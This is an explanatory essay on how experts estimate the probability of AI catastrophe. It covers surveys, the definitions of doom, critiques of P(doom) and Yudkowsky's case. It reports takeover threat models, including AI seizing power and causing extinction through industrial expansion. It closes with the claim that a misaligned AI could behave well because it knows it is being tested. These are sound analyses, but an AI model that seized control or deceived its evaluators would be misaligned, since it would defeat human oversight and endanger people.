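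The figures also overstate how likely these people think it is that AI will kill everyone. The question didn't mention AI, and it covered both extinction and disempowerment from any cause. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another thought extinction fairly hard to bring about, and was mostly thinking of indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. A third would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it. Each respondent's probability of extinction from AI can't be higher than their answer, and for some it was evidently much lower.

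### Who was missing from the summit

Critics of the survey focused on who was invited. One complained that the organisers had favoured people who shared the outlook of a circle centred on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on a few shared offices such as Constellation. According to this critic, the organisers invited people who already partly agreed, gave them memos by central members of the circle, polled them, and reported the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the circle does about 30 percent of the thinking about existential risk.

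An organiser conceded that the event selects for certain views, but thought that many attendees had answered before they saw most of the memos. The memos can hardly have changed the estimates of doom much, because the critic's complaint was that they promoted work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, which matters more for the survey's questions about priorities.

The absence of whole schools of thought is a more serious problem. A second critic named five that differ from the circle: MIRI, the campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how AI systems and human institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. The critic thought the best sign of a diverse meeting would be that it invited the sharpest dissenters from each school, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI.

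MIRI's researchers are far more pessimistic than the summit's median, so estimates from a meeting with few of them will be too low for people concerned about AI risk as a whole. But even if the sample had included another 30 people, all with estimates of 99 percent, the median of the resulting 89 would have been only about 50 percent.

A third objection is that people who aren't worried don't become leaders in AI safety. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away will probably work on something else, and people who worry about the harms of present-day AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend. This is a good reason not to treat 25 percent as the opinion of AI experts in general, but not a reason to reject the survey as a test of the "doomer" label, which is about people who are worried. If nobody at a gathering selected for its concern about extinction is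 certain of it, a less selective gathering is unlikely to include many people who are.

### Earlier surveys of the same field

Bensinger ran a similar survey in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who researched long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. The median answers were 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent.

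The respondents from MIRI, of whom there were only five, gave much higher estimates than the rest. On the second question, their median was 70 percent and their mean 80, compared with a median of 26 percent and a mean of 28 among people who named another employer. The OpenAI staff who replied had a mean of 21 percent. A journalist who took MIRI's estimates as typical of AI safety researchers would have overstated the typical estimate by a factor of nearly three. Individual answers also varied widely, with one respondent giving about 2 percent to both questions and another giving 98 and 96.

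Bensinger, who works at MIRI, had himself overestimated the pessimism of colleagues elsewhere. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like his first question. In the survey, 11 of 19 (58 percent) did. He attributed this partly to changes in the field since 2017, but accepted that it cast some doubt on his original prediction. A researcher who had collected earlier published estimates erred in the other direction, forecasting lower numbers than Bensinger got.

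Bensinger's wording makes his figures hard to interpret, because a future can be drastically less valuable than it might have been and still be good. One respondent noticed this and compromised between two readings, a future that is excellent but falls short of its potential and one in which humanity destroys the world. Others asked how much of the possible value humanity would have to lose. Bensinger had been thinking of losses so large that the exact threshold wouldn't matter, but said afterwards that he might have included a number.

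Another group of researchers had surveyed much the same field in August 2020 and published its results in 2021. Of the 135 people it invited from leading organisations in AI safety and governance, 75 replied. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent. For the next 50 years, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 12 percent.

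These answers were lower than Bensinger's, although they should have been higher because the question also covered catastrophes in which people misuse AI or fight a war that AI made possible. The two teams discussed why. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. Bensinger's respondents also knew that a pessimist was asking, and some had been following an online argument in which he defended high estimates. He let people write in any number, whereas the other team offered a menu with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Without the MIRI staff, Bensinger's median is still well above 10 percent, so his colleagues account for only part of the gap.

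The 2020 survey also measured how sure respondents were of their answers. The researchers described five ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe and asked how likely each was, supposing that a catastrophe had occurred. Respondents then rated their confidence from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for answers as certain as the odds of a fair die. The median rating was 2. Respondents also disagreed widely about the scenarios. At least one person gave each scenario a probability of 70 percent or more, and nearly everybody thought at least one scenario was unlikely. Since entering the field, 69 percent of respondents had come to think the best-known scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world, was less likely.

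### The concerned against the sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, has twice brought worried experts and sceptical forecasters together to see whether they could settle their differences. The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts on various threats, according to a later account by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

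The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. Very few participants, expert or not, thought extinction from AI more likely than not, and the only answers that expressed complete certainty were the seven zeros. Extinction from AI was the largest long-range disagreement between the most and least worried forecasters, but they agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the nearer future.

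The follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), is closer to a test of the label because the Forecasting Research Institute selected participants for their views. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in a relevant field, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

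Eleven people are too few to represent anybody else, but it is striking that a group the institute chose for its concern about AI ended up near the 25 percent of the summit's attendees. Of the two camps, the sceptics were the ones close to certainty, not the "doomers". At 0.12 percent, the sceptics left less than one chance in 800 that they were wrong about the outcome. They may have good grounds for that, since superforecasters have a better record than most experts on short-range questions.

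### Wider groups of researchers

Most people who build or study AI don't work on existential risk, and their estimates are lower than those of people who do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the best-known survey of them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 15 percent of those contacted, 2,778 people, took part. Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. Nearly all of them also gave probabilities, adding up to 100 percent, for possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can outperform humans at every task.

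| Event in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

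The second row shows how much wording matters. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, since it is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Yet the median answer was twice as high among people asked about loss of control, plausibly because their question included a mechanism, which made the outcome easier to imagine.

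The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Only one respondent in ten put the chance of "extremely bad" effects at 25 percent or more. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something like it, which would make many ordinary AI researchers doomers in the loosest sense of the word. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

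The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public every few months. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put it at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert's estimates were 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100.

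The panel's estimates for extinction through such a catastrophe should be lower still, because an event that kills everyone also kills more than 10 percent of people. However, the question leaves out a future in which people survive but lose control to AI, which the summit's organisers and Grace's team both counted. The difference between the panel's 10 percent and the summit's 25 percent therefore doesn't reliably measure how much gloomier the summit's respondents were.

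The panel's experts gave a median probability of 62 percent that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent. People can evidently expect serious accidents from AI without expecting extinction.

Some surveys don't use probabilities. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how far they agreed with each of a list of statements. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten people were AI safety researchers. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements.

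A researcher can consistently think that the public debate exaggerates the danger and that colleagues should still work to reduce it. Citing the 77 percent as proof that experts expect a catastrophe, or the 43 percent as proof that they dismiss the idea, misreads the survey. The safety researchers in the sample were much less divided. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

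Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship he had taken part in. He suggests that some people are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, since the least worried respondents knew fewer of the field's technical terms. The link was weak, and it may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

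### How the audience and the question change the answer

A survey at a public lecture shows how much the selection of respondents can raise the numbers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put questions and counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in a form both before and after the event. Most respondents worked outside universities or had retired. The question was the first of the three extinction questions Grace's team used, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

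The AI authors' median had been 5 percent. The Harvard audience's median was in the 40 to 60 percent band before the event and in the 60 to 80 percent band afterward, while its mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and many had heard the arguments before. The added instruction to disregard regulation and other outside help probably raised the estimates further. The answer form may also have raised them, because it divided the whole range into seven bands, with the middle band centered on 50 percent and everything under 5 percent in a single band at one end.

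Kestin and Soares acknowledge all of these influences except the layout of the bands, where they mention only that respondents chose from bands while the AI authors wrote in numbers. Soares is not neutral, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Their data do show that people can give high estimates and still have considerable doubt. Only 17 percent of the audience felt very or completely confident in their answers before the talk, and 28 percent did afterwards.

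The audience was also more pessimistic than the summit's attendees, most of whom work on existential risk professionally, though the questions were too different for an exact comparison. Anyone who judges people concerned about AI risk by the crowd at a book event will probably overestimate how pessimistic the professionals are.

People who volunteer to forecast AI progress can be an unusual group too. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Among the AI researchers Grace surveyed, 38 percent gave a similar outcome a chance of 10 percent or more. Epoch AI describes the typical participant in the forecasting survey as a junior AI professional who thinks such machines will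 arrive by 2040 and might have horrible consequences, a common outlook in AI safety.

The way Grace's team asked its questions may have affected the AI authors' own figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that, under that assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

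Dietterich's objection applies better to one of the four questions than to the other three. The question about long-run effects asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and its mean was the lowest of the four, at 9 percent. That assumption can't have raised the other figures, because the three questions about extinction didn't include it. His broader complaint, that asking how likely extinction is encourages people to treat it as a real possibility, is harder to answer. He also doubted that many respondents had done a careful analysis before they replied.

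Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the sample left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that busy senior researchers had ignored the survey email, while junior people and those keen to be heard had answered it.

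In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) replied to several criticisms of this kind. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known they would be asked about extinction. Respondents received $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the later questions. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Such people are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm.

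Grace's reply refutes the idea that activists produced the 5 percent median by flooding the survey, but not the worry about wording, which affects indifferent respondents as much as anyone. In a study related to the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when shown the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace points out that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, because the questions included disempowerment and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

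For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" To avoid suggesting a catastrophe, they let the researchers answer in their own words. The team then sorted 3,718 answers into some 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

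The sample was larger than Grace's, with 4,260 usable responses, but the response rate was lower. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent, while Grace, who ran the rival survey, puts it at 4 percent. O'Donovan's team criticises Grace's team for treating researchers as experts who can foresee the future, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

Ananya Karanam, a member of the London team, drew a bolder conclusion in her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering "Our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support that conclusion, because it asked people for their single greatest worry, and someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The 3.4 percent figure is compatible with the AI authors' median of 5 percent, because the first is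 the share of people who rank extinction as their greatest worry and the second is how likely a typical researcher thinks extinction is.

The 3.4 percent in the London survey is a rough upper limit on how many of these researchers were sure of extinction in 2024, because someone sure that AI would kill everyone would hardly name misinformation or job losses as their greatest worry. Some may have expressed the same fear differently, but adding every answer about alignment and control, advanced AI or disempowerment brings the total to only about 10 percent.

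## How definitions and conditions change the number

A person's P(doom) depends on the event, period and conditions they have in mind, whether they have adjusted for other people's views, and how much they expect people to do to prevent a disaster. They can therefore give very different numbers without changing their beliefs.

### One person's beliefs, two numbers

The most discussed route to extinction has three steps. Someone builds superintelligence, it takes control from humans, and humans die out as a result. The probability of the whole sequence is a product:

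P(extinction through takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover given superintelligence) × P(extinction given takeover)

No factor can exceed 1, so the product is never larger than the smallest factor. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the second step but puts the first and third at 50 percent each should put the whole sequence at about 23 percent. *AI Probability Trees* summarises a longer chain of premises by Joe Carlsmith that works the same way.

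Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be misaligned. In 2026 he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. That figure already combines the first two factors. For the third, he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, whose guess in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is 25 percent. Multiplying the two gives:

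35% × 25% = 8.75%, or about 9%

Shlegeris's P(doom) is 35 percent if doom means takeover and about 9 percent if it means extinction. On Rob Bensinger's scale, he would be "AGI-alarmed" by the first definition and only "AGI-wary" by the second. He could also truthfully give a higher number than either by assuming superintelligence. If he thought superintelligence was 70 percent likely within the ten years, to use an invented figure, his estimate of the chance of takeover given superintelligence would be 50 percent.

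The 9 percent is roughly the chance that AI takes over by 2036 and causes human extinction by 2336. Someone had asked Shlegeris about extinction in the next ten years, but Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. He imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years and thinks full extinction may take considerably longer. The chance that everyone is dead by 2036 must be lower than 9 percent, though neither has said by how much.

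Greenblatt's 25 percent figure combines smaller guesses. He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power by acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. He thinks that if these systems had no reason at all to spare people, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for sparing people could be enough to save them.

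He puts the chance that the AI systems have at least a slight wish to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that such a wish fails to save people at about 20 percent, for instance because rival AI systems are racing each other. That leaves around a 70 percent chance that the wish exists and is enough. After further adjustments, he puts extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. AI systems that actively want people dead add about 4 points, and killing during the takeover itself adds about 5, which brings the total close to his 25 percent. He also expects many deaths in the futures where humanity survives, so that on average about half of the people now alive would die in a takeover.

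The estimate depends heavily on the 85 percent figure. One reader who accepted the outline of the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, partly because developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people would probably have prevented the takeover too. On that view, nearly every takeover ends in extinction, so a 35 percent chance of takeover means about a 30 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He also doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does, because the survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of the future.

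### What counts as doom

A reader discussing King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagined two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs. Both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is particularly worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives a p(doom) of 90 percent, while Bob counts only extinction, gives 5 percent, and says that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob sees a 5 percent chance of losing control, when he actually sees a 95 percent chance and accepts it.

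Two people can also give the same number and fear different things. *Taboo P(doom)* contrasts someone who expects machines to strip humans for their atoms with someone who expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone might live very well. These dangers plausibly call for different remedies. Some people think AI might kill 99.999 percent of humanity but keep a few thousand people alive for science or for trade with aliens. They still give a P(doom) of about zero because they define doom as the death of every person.

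How much two people disagree can depend heavily on the definition. Vitalik Buterin gave 12 percent for doom, and extinction by 2050 makes up at least 9 points of that. A LessWrong member who thought that share odd gave 60 percent for doom and 10 percent for extinction by 2050. Their estimates differ by a factor of five on doom but are nearly the same on extinction by 2050. A list that prints only the doom estimates would place Buterin with Hinton and the LessWrong member nearer to Kokotajlo.

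Extinction could also happen without a takeover. Andrew Critch's 85 percent appears in the lists without a definition, but in an online discussion he divided it into 35 percent for extinction after a loss of control and another 50 percent for what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which an economy that no longer depends on people gradually stops supporting human life. The three-step product leaves out this 50 percent, the larger part of his estimate.

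### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano broke down his estimates in April 2023 because people had misinterpreted some numbers he mentioned on a podcast. He had given perhaps a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported both figures but used only the 50 percent in its headline.

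His written estimate of 46 percent, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, has four parts.

| What goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its prospects in some other way during rapid change | 15% |
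| Total | 46% |

The last 15 percent includes outcomes that need not kill anyone, such as permanent dystopia, unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and "driving ourselves crazy". Of the 22 percent for takeover, 11 points are for takeovers in which most humans die within the ten years. Adding the 9 percent for other causes gives a 20 percent chance that most humans die. So in more than half of the futures that Christiano counted as irreversibly messed up, most people survive those ten years.

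By "most" he meant more than half, so even the 20 percent is not an estimate of extinction. He admitted being imprecise about this in the 9 percent row, where he had treated most humans dying and all humans dying as nearly the same. Only the 15 percent for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his job. He had thought about the other questions only in passing and advised readers not to rely on those answers.

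A writer could make Christiano look calm by quoting his 11 percent figure, or desperate by quoting 46 percent. Even a well-informed correspondent, whose own answer to the last question was 80 to 90 percent, had assumed Christiano's was closer to 20 percent than to 50.

### The period and the precautions

King lists several events that people call doom, including the death of humanity within 5 to 10 years and within 80 to 200 years. He adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone. That chance can only grow as the period gets longer, so a high estimate with no end date may reflect little more than doubt that humanity will be lucky forever.

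The period an estimate covers can also change when people repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, September 2026) quoted Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent "within the next decade" and then described it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. If the risk were constant from year to year, 10 percent over a decade would be about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

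Estimates also depend on a less visible assumption about how much people will do to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano's estimates allow for the efforts he expects people to make. Without those efforts, his 15 percent estimate for takeover by human-built systems rises to about 50 percent. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90 percent likely, assuming nothing else went wrong first. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption. It's hard to separate measures against takeover from the ordinary work of making a product do what its buyers want.

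Some people's estimates depend almost entirely on which precautions are taken. One LessWrong member put the chance that any human will be alive in 100 years at 7 percent, but said it would rise to 98 percent if all AI research somehow stopped. That is a P(doom) of 93 percent as things stand and 2 percent after a complete halt. The member believes that one very difficult decision would remove almost all of the danger, but anyone who heard only the 93 percent might take them for a fatalist.

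The same omission can make worried people sound relaxed. A critic of P(doom) has met people who give a low figure because they think charging ahead would obviously be extremely dangerous and trust humanity to slow down. The figure alone doesn't show how dangerous they think charging ahead would be. They may want the same precautions as the person who said 93 percent and disagree only about whether governments and companies will take them.

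*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* proposes giving at least two figures, one for the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and one for the overall probability. A single figure mixes the question of how hard it is to survive superintelligence with the question of how competently humanity will behave. A reader objected that developers will have changed their techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the risk, and people would quote it as a forecast anyway. That is a good reason to print the condition next to the number, but a single figure would still mix the two questions.

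### How Bengio and Hinton reached their figures

Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent estimate combined several probabilities. He gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent, so he must have allowed for something else that lowers the result, perhaps the chance that the attack would fail.

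This makes his estimate broader than takeover, since it includes people who use AI as a weapon. It also includes a large reduction for the chance that human-level AI would not arrive in time. If all the catastrophes he had in mind depend on such AI, his estimate would be 40 percent assuming it arrives, twice the number in the lists. A reader who is sure that human-level AI is coming and uses Bengio's 20 percent as the risk from it mistakenly includes that reduction.

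Geoffrey Hinton explained his two figures, more than 50 percent and 10 to 20 percent, in a Q&A with METR in June 2024. He said of the higher figure, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." The lower figure, he explained, took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Both numbers are sincere estimates, but they suit different purposes. The lower one is Hinton's best forecast, because it allows for the fact that other well-informed people disagree with him and he may be wrong. The higher one is better for averaging the opinions of many experts. For example, suppose two people are guessing the number of beans in a jar. The first guesses 1,000. The second privately thinks there are 5,000, but sees the first guess and writes down 3,000. Their own opinions average 3,000, but the written guesses average 2,000, because the first person's opinion is counted twice.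 Averaging Hinton's 10 to 20 percent with the estimates of the sceptics he deferred to makes the same mistake.

An estimate of P(doom) can make someone seem more certain than they are if it leaves out their own ignorance. One critic of P(doom) says he fails whenever he tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well without some mysterious breakthrough. In that sense, his P(doom) is 100 percent. But he doesn't believe anyone can be 100 percent sure of such a thing, and his estimate falls a lot once he accounts for what he doesn't know. A journalist who quoted only the 100 percent figure would make him seem certain of doom.

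Hinton's independent impression was only "more than 50 percent", and he adjusts it a long way to allow for other people's views. The adjusted number might similarly understate his conviction, but the size of the adjustment shows that he doesn't regard his own reasoning as decisive.

### The case against the numbers

Many critics think these probability estimates aren't worth interpreting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a careful case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

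One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of other drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

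The second is deduction from a theory. Nobody has recorded a catastrophic asteroid impact, but scientists can estimate the risk of one by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on future technology and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory for those.

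The estimates rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the organisers' graph. The participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They suggested, for example, that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident.

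A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even when the risk is one in a million. Forecasters get better scores for giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, and under another it would take about a trillion. Nobody could therefore tell from superforecasters' scores whether they habitually exaggerate tiny risks.

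This is a strong argument against treating any particular P(doom) as knowledge, but a weaker reason to relax. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the estimates may be too high and leave aside the reasons why they may be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the risk is high, since an unknown probability may not be small.

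Shendruk makes a similar case for a general audience and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She doesn't think combining the hunches helps, because an average of baseless numbers is also baseless. She also complains that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. For example, scammers used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take almost a million dollars from an 86-year-old woman.

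Some people who take the risk very seriously also dislike P(doom). King defends using probabilities in principle, but he thinks that they sound strange to most people and that attaching them to a claim that already sounds strange makes listeners reject both. He would rather say that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives on an unproven technology. He also thinks the term "P(doom)" encourages outsiders to see "doomers" as a single group, which they can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument.

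Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom some people credit with inventing P(doom), has asked others to stop using it. In 2008 he advised against making up numerical probabilities by methods that involve no numbers. He would prefer to ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. His objection counts against the idea that using the number marks someone as close to certain of doom, since he is the most famous of the people who are.

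False precision makes p(doom) estimates easier to criticize. Liam Robins gave his as 3.38 percent in a 2025 essay, then titled the sequel *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026). A fivefold rise in little more than a year suggests that the decimals in the first figure were meaningless.

### What a guess reveals about the person guessing

Even if the critics are entirely right about the numbers, a stated P(doom) still shows how sure the person giving it is. Similarly, a doctor can safely conclude that a patient who rates a pain at three out of ten isn't in agony, even though the rating doesn't measure damage to the body.

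Gold, a critic of the figures, describes them as "subjective credences", or degrees of belief, and accepts that they can help people compare and revise their beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also critics, allow that the estimates may only be a way to signal that some experts consider the risk significant. "If that's all they are, so be it," they write, though they doubt that this requires numbers.

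Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, defends asking guests for their probability of doom. He concedes that arguing over whether it is 30 or 70 percent would waste time, but he wants to know whether a guest is between 10 and 90 percent or is confident one way or the other. He finds that this often explains the guest's views on policy. Shapira calls himself a doomer, by which, according to Robins, he means that there is a roughly 50 percent chance of AI killing everyone within our lifetimes.

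The defence assumes that people say what they think. Narayanan and Kapoor share King's suspicion that some people give a high P(doom) to show which side they are on. If so, those people are less certain of doom than their published figures suggest. People who publish low figures out of caution are a bigger problem for the defence. A few of those who say 10 percent could privately believe 90, but it is much less plausible that most respondents to an anonymous survey hide their views in this way.

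Unstable estimates can still show that someone isn't certain of doom. Christiano's answers might vary between 33 and 66 percent, but the answers of someone who was certain wouldn't vary that much. Another researcher, replying to him, gave 31 percent to doom, 36 percent to things being fine and 33 percent to outcomes that fit none of his categories. These figures are nearly useless as a forecast, but they show very clearly that he doesn't know what will happen.

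The main weakness is that "doom" is ambiguous. In the imaginary conversation with Alice, Bob says 5 percent although he is almost certain that humanity will lose control of its future. Citing his answer to show that he isn't certain of doom would be correct if "doom" means extinction, but wrong if it means disempowerment. The February 2026 summit survey avoids this problem because its question covered extinction and permanent disempowerment together. Even with that broader definition, the median answer was 25 percent.

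Leaving out a condition can make people look more certain than they are. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built, but thinks there is an even chance that governments will prevent that. Their overall probability of extinction from superintelligence is 47.5 percent. If a report quoted the 95 percent without the condition that superintelligence is built, they would appear nearly certain of extinction.

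## What the people closest to certainty claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. They say people can still prevent this by not building it. Yudkowsky (2022) gave some forty reasons for the first claim in *AGI Ruin*, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

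Yudkowsky would accept a sufficiently useful AI system if it had a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for proof that the system is safe, or for it to share every human value. He also thinks alignment is possible. If researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he claims they won't find the methods in time without it.

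### The argument step by step

Developers make an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better on some measure, not by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky argues that this lets them control how the system behaves in training but not what it wants. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people by a single measure, how well they passed on their genes, yet people did not come to want that, and they invented contraception. The mismatch did little harm to reproduction until technology gave people options their ancestors never had.

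He expects something similar when an AI system becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Developers can't train it by letting it try to kill them and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Yudkowsky thinks abilities carry over better than goals do. Training corrects false beliefs because they produce wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goals can get a perfect score as long as those goals lead to the right behaviour on the tests. It may even behave well because it understands that it is being tested.

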